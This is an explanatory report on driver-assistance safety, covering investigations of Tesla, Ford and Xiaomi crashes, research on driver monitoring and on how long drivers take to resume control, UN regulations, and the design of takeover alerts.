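Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports 78 crashes in which the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. NHTSA concluded that the system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot let them do, which left "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

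These figures show that many drivers were not watching the road when they needed to intervene. They do not give a rate, because nobody counted the times when an Autopilot driver looked up and braked. Drivers without any automation also hit parked fire engines, so the figures alone do not show whether Autopilot makes such crashes more likely.

Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall of 2,031,220 cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the automatic steering on and off, added checks on the driver, and let the car suspend the feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings.

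Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of cars that already had it. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures only how many cars received the update.

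### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla no longer offers Autopilot and now sells FSD (Supervised), which also works on city streets. Findings about one system may not apply to the other, but the driver has the same job in both.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had learned of further crashes with late or missing warnings from Tesla's replies to it. NHTSA found that in each of these crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Only a driver who was already watching the road could have prevented them, and conditions such as glare make watching harder for people too.

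A crash in October 2026 happened at a scene much like those that prompted the 2021 investigation. California Highway Patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield with flares and cones after a fatal collision. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, a Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

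If he was right, the car failed to respond to the closure and its driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. However, Digital Trends notes that the driver's statement is the main evidence so far that FSD was active. A crash in June is a good reason to wait for the car's data. A Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. A month later, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the driver in a fatal crash, apparently the same one, had overridden the system.

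### What driver monitoring measures

Driver monitoring uses cameras and sensors to check whether the driver is watching the road and able to act. The oldest method measures torque, the small twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. It is cheap, but it does not detect where the driver is looking. It is also easy to fool, and owners of older Teslas could do so by wedging an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. The sensor can also miss a driver's hands when they hold the wheel very lightly or very still.

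A cabin camera gives more direct evidence. Software finds the driver's face, estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing, and assigns each glance to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. If the driver looks away from the windscreen for too long, the car alerts them.

Camera monitoring has to see the driver's eyes. Tesla's owner's manual warns that its camera monitoring does not activate when something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, travelling at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. Digital Trends also mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads.

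Two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in 2024 show that a driver-monitoring system can misjudge whether the driver is paying attention even when its camera has a clear view. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system for mapped highways, and both hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car's records show that in the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, and at the road for one second, in glances of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. His glances at the road were too short for him to recognise a stopped Honda. The monitoring software still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

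The software did so because it counted only unbroken time away from the road. The alert came after five seconds, and in most cases a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could keep looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2, seeing the road only 4% of the time, without getting an alert. The San Antonio driver did get two alerts in his last half minute, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked back at the road briefly, then returned to the screen.

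In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing forward with both eyes open for the last five seconds before the crash. She was holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB asked another person to sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot capture anything between the wheel and the road.

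That crash is weaker evidence about attention than the one in San Antonio, because the driver was also impaired by alcohol and was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. In both crashes, though, another driver had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, and the board found that each Ford driver had an adequate opportunity to react.

The board also found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid braking for bridges and signs that the sensors mistake for cars. The owner's manual did not include this limit. It applies to police cars parked on a motorway, so drivers were the main safeguard in a situation they had no particular reason to expect. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA's defects office has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise.

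### Eyes on the road without attention

Even a perfect record of where the driver looks would not show what the driver is thinking. People's minds wander most when little is happening, and a driver can look at a hazard while assuming the car will deal with it.

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, and explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this. Interviews suggested that many had expected the car to act.

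The test track may have encouraged that trust, since people assume that researchers will not let them be harmed. Some may also have thought the object was harmless because it was soft. The figure on public roads could be much lower than 28%, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better cameras alone will solve the problem.

At a crash scene, a driver who sees an officer may still wait to find out whether the car has detected the officer and will slow down. Each second of waiting uses up distance the driver needs for braking.

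### Rules and ratings for monitoring

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets the warning sequence for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. The sequence for a driver who looks away runs as follows:

1. After five seconds at most, the car asks the driver to look at the road.
2. If the driver does not respond, the car repeats the request more insistently.
3. The car then tells the driver to take back full control.
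4. If the driver still does nothing, the car treats them as unavailable and brings itself to a stop.

Systems that require hands on the wheel use a similar sequence for drivers who let go. The car must also disable the feature for the rest of the trip if the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention.

BlueCruise already followed a similar sequence in 2024, ending with braking, and it did not help in San Antonio because each glance at the road started the count again. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, has stricter criteria for its top scores. The NTSB compares them with the Ford system:

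| | Ford system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that met the Euro NCAP criteria would probably have warned him about his pattern of glances before the crash. He might not have stopped using the navigation, though, since he had continued after two ordinary alerts.

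The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards around Level 2 systems. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects an object such as a phone in the driver's hand, and whether it registers a weight on the wheel as a hand. In its first ratings, in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems tested scored "poor", including those from Ford and Tesla.

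The United States has no binding standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The safety board wants NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and repeats its alerts quickly. The board asked for performance standards in 2020, but NHTSA is still doing research.

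### Whether stricter monitoring changes behaviour

Reminders change drivers' behavior but may not make them more attentive. In 2024 the IIHS published a small study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. Over more than 12,000 miles, they triggered nearly 4,000 attention warnings, about half of them with a hand already on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within seconds by nudging the wheel, and over the weeks they let far fewer warnings escalate.

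The drivers may have learned to stay engaged, or they may have learned how much movement the sensor required and when. The institute's researchers made the same distinction, and a torque sensor cannot show which explanation is right. Cameras make it harder to satisfy the system without paying attention, because the driver must at least look at the road, but Volvo's test shows that a driver can do this and still fail to act.

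Stricter monitoring should help most with sleeping drivers. Closed eyes are easier to detect than a wandering mind, and a driver who is asleep cannot learn to pass the camera's checks. A car could refuse to start its Level 2 system when the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes. That would annoy people who wear dark sunglasses, but it would close the gap that Tesla's manual describes.

### Whether to rely on the driver at all

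Google was the first large developer to decide against relying on a driver to take over. In 2012 it lent employees prototype cars that drove themselves on motorways, and told them to watch the road at all times and that cameras would record them. The company later described one employee turning round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, said in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. Google dropped the product and set out to build cars that need no help from an occupant.

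This is persuasive evidence that instructions alone do not keep drivers attentive, since the employees knew the rules and knew they were being filmed. It is less informative about monitoring, because the cameras only recorded the drivers and did not warn them. Google also chose which stories to tell, and the conclusion suited a company that wanted to run driverless taxis. Later evidence from Autopilot and BlueCruise, which did warn drivers, largely supports the same conclusion.

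Carmakers that sell Level 2 and Level 3 systems think that monitoring and a limited operating domain make it acceptable to rely on a driver. At Level 2, their best argument is that supervision does not have to be perfect, because safety depends on how often the car makes a mistake that the driver also misses. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 2% of them (all these figures are invented). One mistake goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. If a better car makes one every 10,000 miles and its more relaxed driver misses 10%, one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, which is safer. But if the relaxed driver misses 30%, one goes uncorrected about every 33,000 miles, and the better car is more dangerous than the old one.

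Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which case applies. Tesla maintains that driving with FSD is far safer than driving without it. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures the car and driver together. But in a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind the claim weak and misleading. A fair comparison would use similar roads, cars of similar age and the same definition of a crash. In 2024, the insurers' researchers studied other makers' Level 2 systems and found no convincing evidence that the systems prevent crashes.

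The official crash reports cannot settle the question either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 incidents with NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. Much of that gap is probably due to how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars usually report a crash automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

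The safety board says that people are poorly suited to supervising automation, but instead of a ban it asks for better monitoring and for speed limits matched to what the systems can do. That is defensible if monitoring mainly has to stop drivers from sleeping or using their phones, but monitoring can't be expected to keep them ready for a failure that the car almost never has.

Relying on a driver is easier to justify in principle at Level 3, because the car issues a takeover request and the driver does not have to catch its mistakes. There is little direct evidence for this. The US has about one road death per 130 million km, so the Arcfox fleet, which has driven 150,000 km, would have to drive nearly 900 times as far before one death would be expected at that rate. The argument also depends on the car issuing the request, which does not happen in a silent failure.

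Carmakers could rely less on drivers to pay attention unprompted at emergency scenes. A Level 2 car that detects flashing lights or flares could require the driver to look at the road and hold the wheel, without first waiting for five seconds of distraction, and slow down until the driver complies. The driver would then have to be alert for a minute or so at a time, which people do much better than staying alert for hours.

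## How much time the driver needs

A driver reading a book in a Level 3 car usually steers or brakes within about three seconds of a takeover request. Drivers often need ten seconds or more to drive well again, and some are far slower than average. On a motorway, a delay of a few seconds can make a driver hit a crash scene they could otherwise have stopped short of.

### From the request to stable driving

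A takeover has six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. The car issues the takeover request.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is happening and what to do about it.
5. The driver makes a first deliberate input by steering or braking.
6. The driver's steering and speed settle.

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) uses this definition in a review of 100 articles. Researchers generally count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel.

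Other researchers measure how long drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel. This is easier to measure, but it hardly varies between easy and difficult situations, probably because people grab the wheel by reflex. The time drivers take to decide what to do varies more. A driver who is holding the wheel but has not yet spotted the police officer in the road is not ready to follow the officer's directions.

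Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements and arm muscle activity of 15 people taking over driving on a test rig. After the takeover request, the drivers scanned the mirrors and the road, then fixed their gaze ahead, then steered. They hardly steered in the first second, overshot between about two and six seconds, and became steady after that. With less warning, they finished scanning sooner and may have noticed less of the road. Fifteen drivers are too few to establish the exact times, but the order of events is plausible.

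*Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) describes drivers who looked at the road after a takeover request, then went back to their phones before taking control.

### How long drivers take

The most widely cited average comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which pooled 520 results from 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Part of that range reflects the urgency of the situation. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers take longer when they are under no time pressure, and that drivers busy with another task are slower and their times vary more.

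Traffic also affects how much time the driver needs. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger and older drivers took over at 120 km/h, some during a phone conversation. The table gives their mean takeover times in seconds.

| Traffic (vehicles per km of lane) | Younger, no task | Younger, on phone | Older, no task | Older, on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (up to 10) | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
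| Medium (10 to 20) | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| Heavy (20 or more) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from light to medium traffic added about 0.8 seconds, and heavier traffic added little more. The phone conversation added only about 0.15 seconds on average, and age made no consistent difference. Reading may delay drivers more, since it takes their eyes off the road. In a 2018 study of drivers who had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61. Traffic at a crash scene is likely to be heavy, because a closed lane quickly produces a queue.

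Most of these results come from driving simulators, and times on real roads look shorter. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data and reasonably warn that simulator results may not carry over to the road. But these data don't show that ordinary owners need only a second, because the people in the manufacturers' cars were most likely trained test drivers who were already watching the road, while a Level 3 owner may be watching a film.

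### Driving after the takeover

A driver may still drive poorly after making the first deliberate input. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers by 58 people in a moving simulator. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town, and most got five seconds' notice. The researchers treated a measure as settled once it no longer differed from its later values.

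| Measure | Time to settle after the driver took over |
|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road | About 2 seconds |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental effort | About 6 seconds |
| Steering | About 8 seconds |
| Speed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Heart rate | More than 10 seconds |
| Sweating response of the skin | Not settled when measurement ended |

The drivers' eyes were back on the road about six seconds before their steering settled. A car that checks only where the driver is looking would therefore classify the driver as ready too early. The study followed each takeover for less than 20 seconds, so it could not detect slower changes. The drivers took over for routine reasons, such as a pedestrian crossing or a parking space, and steering might well take longer to settle in an emergency.

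Other methods give longer times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, and the means in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. These figures may be too high, because people probably wait before they call themselves stable. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used eye-tracking and vehicle data to put the time to resume control at about 15 seconds. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* cites earlier research in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. In another experiment that Gruden and colleagues describe, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane, and this went on for over five minutes.

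These numbers differ partly because they measure different things, and there is no agreed test of when a takeover is complete. But nearly all of them are several times the average takeover time. If the steering takes eight seconds to settle after an average takeover of 2.72 seconds, the total is 10.7 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 300 metres.

A driver who has just taken over also has a lot to look at. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people looked at the speedometer more and more after taking over, presumably because they now had to control the speed themselves. At a crash scene, checking the speedometer leaves less time to look for the officer.

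### A crash beyond a bend

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 278 metres in ten. The average is a poor guide to how long slow drivers take, because takeover times are skewed. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, has this shape. The table below assumes a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale.

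| Share of drivers who have responded | Takeover time | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 seconds | 67 metres |
| 95% | 5.5 seconds | 152 metres |
| 99% | 7.7 seconds | 213 metres |
| 99.9% | 11.3 seconds | 313 metres |

One driver in a hundred therefore needs more than about 7.7 seconds. The 0.5 is an assumption. It implies a standard deviation of 53% of the mean, which is slightly pessimistic for a single situation, since the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 26% to 61%. But drivers on real roads face many different situations, which widens the spread.

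Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway that curves round a hill. Beyond the bend, police have closed its lane after a crash, and an officer is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. The hill hides the scene until the car is 200 metres away. The car detects the flashing lights at once and issues a takeover request. If it holds its speed, it will reach the closure in 7.2 seconds.

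Firm braking (6 m/s²) stops a car travelling at 100 km/h in about 64 metres, so a driver who has to stop must start braking within 4.9 seconds. On the assumptions above, about one driver in 13 would be too late, and one in 70 would still not have responded when the car reached the closure.

Even this is probably optimistic, because in a typical experiment the driver only has to brake or steer round a single obstacle. Finding an officer and working out where the officer wants the car to go is harder. If the extra difficulty added two seconds to everyone's takeover time (an invented figure), more than one driver in three would act too late to stop.

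Slowing down early gives the driver much more time. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request until it reaches 50 km/h, it takes 10.9 seconds to cover the same 200 metres instead of 7.2. The driver also takes over a slower car, which can stop in 16 metres under firm braking.

### When a budget is too short or too long

Experimenters most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Gold and colleagues helped to establish that figure with a 2013 experiment, but they found that drivers given seven seconds were still poorly aware of the situation, so it looks more like a minimum than a target.

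Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, and two of those eight had tested only one budget. Most of this research can therefore show that a short budget is bad, but not when extra time stops helping.

According to the review, a budget can also be too long. In its sketch of the relationship, an inverted U, takeover quality rises as the budget grows, peaks, and then slowly falls. A driver who gets a request very early may see an empty road, assume the request is a false alarm and go back to the film. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In the 2013 experiment, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds when the budget rose from five to seven seconds.

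There is little evidence for the downward side of the curve, and Liang and colleagues present the curve as a starting point for research. In one of the 11 studies, researchers tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged ten seconds acceptable because safety improved little beyond that. In another experiment, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. A slower response is harmless in itself if the driver has spent the time looking around.

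At the bend, an early request could come from a traffic service that reports the crash while the car is still a kilometre away. At 100 km/h, that would give the driver 36 seconds, but the crash would be out of sight for most of that time, so the request would have to include the reason.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The text of UN Regulation 157 published in 2023 sets no fixed time for the driver to take over. It requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and how much is sufficient depends on the event. The common claim that the regulation gives the driver ten seconds is only partly true.

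For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop completely before the event if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however close that is. The ten seconds are the minimum wait before the car may begin an automatic stop. The table shows the sequence at a constant 100 km/h for a driver who does nothing.

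| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the request | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the alert more insistent | 111 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the automatic stop | 278 metres |
| About 17 seconds | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 374 metres |

The regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for braking during the stop, so gentler braking would make the last distance longer. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the same sequence takes 19 seconds and 524 metres. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. A 2025 supplement does not appear to change these times, judging by the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

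The system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver. It may slow down, or stop if the situation requires it. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, so an approved car at the bend should be able to avoid hitting the closure without the driver's help. It still needs the driver to understand the officer and follow the officer's directions, but that can wait until the car has slowed down. This works only if the system recognises cones, flares and a person on foot as a blocked lane, and Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes suggest that it may not.

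If the driver responds to a request to take over by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation allows the system to switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering or braking with a hand on the wheel. In either case, the system does not have to check whether the driver has understood the scene.

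Once the system switches off, the car is not allowed to fall back automatically to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Emergency braking stays available, and the car may ease the driver in with some corrective steering. The rule prevents confusion about who is driving, but it gives drivers little help during the eight to ten seconds when their steering and speed are still settling.

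### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed budget will be too short for some drivers and longer than necessary for others. An adaptive budget tries to fit the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to brake or change lanes after the driver's first deliberate input. The car could predict the takeover time from traffic density, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Liang and colleagues describe measures of visual attention, such as eye tracking, as ready for deployment in one part of their review but as an emerging method in another.

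The same three researchers looked for the right buffer in an experiment with 57 drivers, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). In a fixed simulator, the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task on a screen. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car issued a takeover request because of a collision seven seconds ahead. The driver had to move to the left lane, pass the collision and return to the right lane. Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of memory task difficulty. Afterwards they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

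No driver crashed, but denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe. The memory task had a weaker effect. Takeovers were smoothest and most comfortable with a buffer of five to six seconds. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds in total, and slower drivers wanted more time than quicker ones. The researchers used these preferences to derive a simple rule, which adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

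The experiment supports a five-second buffer less strongly than it first appears to. Every request came seven seconds before the collision, so the drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds were those who had responded within one or two seconds. They may have been better drivers or had an emptier road, so a driver who responds more slowly might not do as well with the same buffer. The experiment also tested only seven seconds' notice, so it could not show whether much longer notice does harm.

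The rule can also, oddly, give less time to a driver who is predicted to take over more slowly. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth curve would avoid this. The rule came 13% closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed seven seconds did, but a fixed nine seconds might have done about as well, since most drivers wanted more time. None of the drivers experienced an adaptive time budget.

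At the bend, the rule gives the average driver about 9.1 seconds, or 252 metres at 100 km/h. A driver who needs 7.7 seconds to respond would get 13 seconds, or 361 metres. The car has only 200 metres, and it cannot issue a request before it detects the crash, whatever formula it uses. Liang and colleagues accept that their method is mainly for non-urgent situations.

Designers could also use the formula to set the car's speed. With a 200-metre view, the car would have to enter the bend at no more than 79 km/h to give the average driver 9.1 seconds, or 55 km/h for a driver who needs 13 seconds. Few owners would accept slowing down this much on every bend, but a car might reasonably do it when its cabin camera shows that the driver is absorbed in a film, or when a traffic service has reported an incident nearby.

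### The Xiaomi crash at Tongling

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire. All three people in it died. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. According to Jiemian, the roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane.

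Xiaomi published a log of the last seconds, which Carscoops reports as follows:

| Time | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to brake. |
| One second later | The driver takes over, with the wheel 22 degrees to the left and the brake at 31%. |
| Two seconds after the warning | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake at 38%. |
| Shortly afterwards | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h. |

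The exact moment of impact is uncertain. China Daily quotes Xiaomi as saying the collision came one second after the driver reacted, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts it three seconds after. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the impact no more than three seconds after the warning.

By the usual definition, the driver's takeover time was about one second, well below the average of 2.72 seconds. Judged by takeover time alone, this would be an excellent response. But at 116 km/h a car covers 97 metres in three seconds, and firm braking needs about 86 metres to stop it, so even a driver who braked firmly after one second would have hit the barrier. Harder braking would have reduced the speed of the impact. The moderate pressure on the pedal and the quick change of steering suggest that the driver was still working out where to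 go, although the log has only one entry per second, which is not detailed enough to prove this.

Since this was a Level 2 system, the driver should already have been watching the road. Lew (2025) reports in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* that the car had earlier alerted her because she did not seem to be holding the wheel. Her inattention may have contributed, but the car also detected the obstacle very late, and its separate emergency braking was not designed to respond to barriers or traffic cones.

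OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the crash led Chinese regulators to finalise stricter rules for driver assistance. According to TechNode, government guidelines from September 2024 had already suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. At 116 km/h, the car would have had to recognise the closed lane in the dark from 322 metres away to give its driver ten seconds.

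## Designing the takeover alert

A better choice of light, sound or vibration gets the average driver to take over about half a second sooner. That would probably not have been enough to prevent the crash at Tongling. When an officer is waving traffic across a solid line, an earlier first alert and a more informative message are likely to help more.

### Sight, sound and touch

A car can alert its driver with a light or display, a sound, or vibrations in the seat or steering wheel. Yoon and colleagues tested these alerts in a driving simulator for *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions* (2019). The table shows mean takeover times in seconds for two of the tasks that kept drivers busy, as Liang and colleagues report them. The standard deviation, or spread between drivers, is in brackets.

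| Alert | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 (1.10) | 2.42 (1.09) |
| Vibration | 2.49 (1.35) | 2.18 (1.33) |
| Sound | 2.32 (1.29) | 2.23 (1.27) |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 (0.91) | 1.88 (0.80) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 (0.99) | 2.05 (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 (1.08) | 1.97 (0.95) |
| All three | 2.22 (1.07) | 1.95 (1.07) |

In both tasks, drivers responded faster to every combination of alerts than to any single alert, but adding a third sense to the best pair did not help. The slowest and fastest times, 2.56 and 1.88 seconds, differ partly because they come from different tasks. Within a single task, the best alert saved about half a second, in which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 13 to 15 metres.

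The spread in takeover times between drivers is about twice as large as the time saved by adding vibration to the visual alert. If takeover times followed bell curves, a random driver watching a video would respond sooner with the combined alert than another such driver with only the visual alert about two times in three. So designers can't rely on the alert to make a slow driver respond quickly.

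Averages also leave out drivers who never respond. Yoon and colleagues found that some people who were on the phone or using a smartphone failed to take over at all when the alert was only visual. Preventing such failures is a better reason to alert two senses than saving half a second, because a driver who has headphones on or is looking at a tablet may miss one signal but is less likely to miss both. The time saved can also be much larger. *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* cites an experiment in which adding sound to a visual warning got drivers' hands on the wheel 3.9 seconds sooner on average.

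Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, recommend using sound or vibration to get the driver's attention, and pictures or speech to explain the situation. Vibration is poor at conveying complicated information.

Where the car displays a message affects where the driver looks first. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each received four takeover requests on public roads. In 72% of cases, they looked at the instrument cluster behind the wheel before moving their hands and feet. All the drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds. The requests came after only five or six minutes of automated driving, so the drivers may have been more alert than they would be after an hour.

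A message on the windscreen would keep the driver's eyes nearer the road than one on the centre console, but someone absorbed in a tablet may not see it. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested both positions in a simulator and suggest adapting the display to the situation. They favour the windscreen for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and the centre console for hazardous ones in simple surroundings. A crash scene is both hazardous and complex, so neither recommendation covers it. The simplest answer may be to show the message in both places and pause whatever is playing on the car's own screen.

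### Strength and stages

More urgent alerts do not always produce faster responses. Gomaa and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent cues on straight roads, but on curves they responded more slowly to urgent cues than to mild ones. An urgent alert may get the driver's attention without helping them decide what to do on a difficult stretch of road.

Most research has used a single alert, according to *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, and has paid little attention to how drivers prepare before they act. A staged alert gives them time to prepare. It might run as follows:

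1. An early notice asks the driver to look at the road while the car keeps driving.
2. A takeover request asks the driver to resume driving.
3. An urgent warning follows if the driver does not respond, with a louder sound or a tug of the seat belt.
4. The car slows down, which gains time and is itself a signal that the driver can feel.

For a planned handover, such as a motorway exit, the early notice can be a countdown. *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions* tested a countdown and a shrinking or growing bar, followed by a takeover request with a sound and a windscreen warning. A countdown makes less sense at a crash scene, because it is unclear whether the car will need the driver at all.

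Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, studied alerts for situations where the driver might need to take over. Their drivers played a game on a tablet while a simulated car approached pedestrian crossings. Twelve seconds before each crossing, the car sounded a gong, showed a yellow icon and played the words "Please monitor". If pedestrians stepped out, the car played a sharp double beep and "Please take-over" with five seconds left to brake.

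Every driver looked up after the early notice, on average within 0.7 seconds. Drivers who prepared their hands began moving them after 2.1 seconds, and those who prepared their feet began moving them after 3.2 seconds, well before any request to take over. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that drivers took over faster and kept a larger margin before a collision when they received both the early notice and the request than when they received the request alone.

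### False and needless alerts

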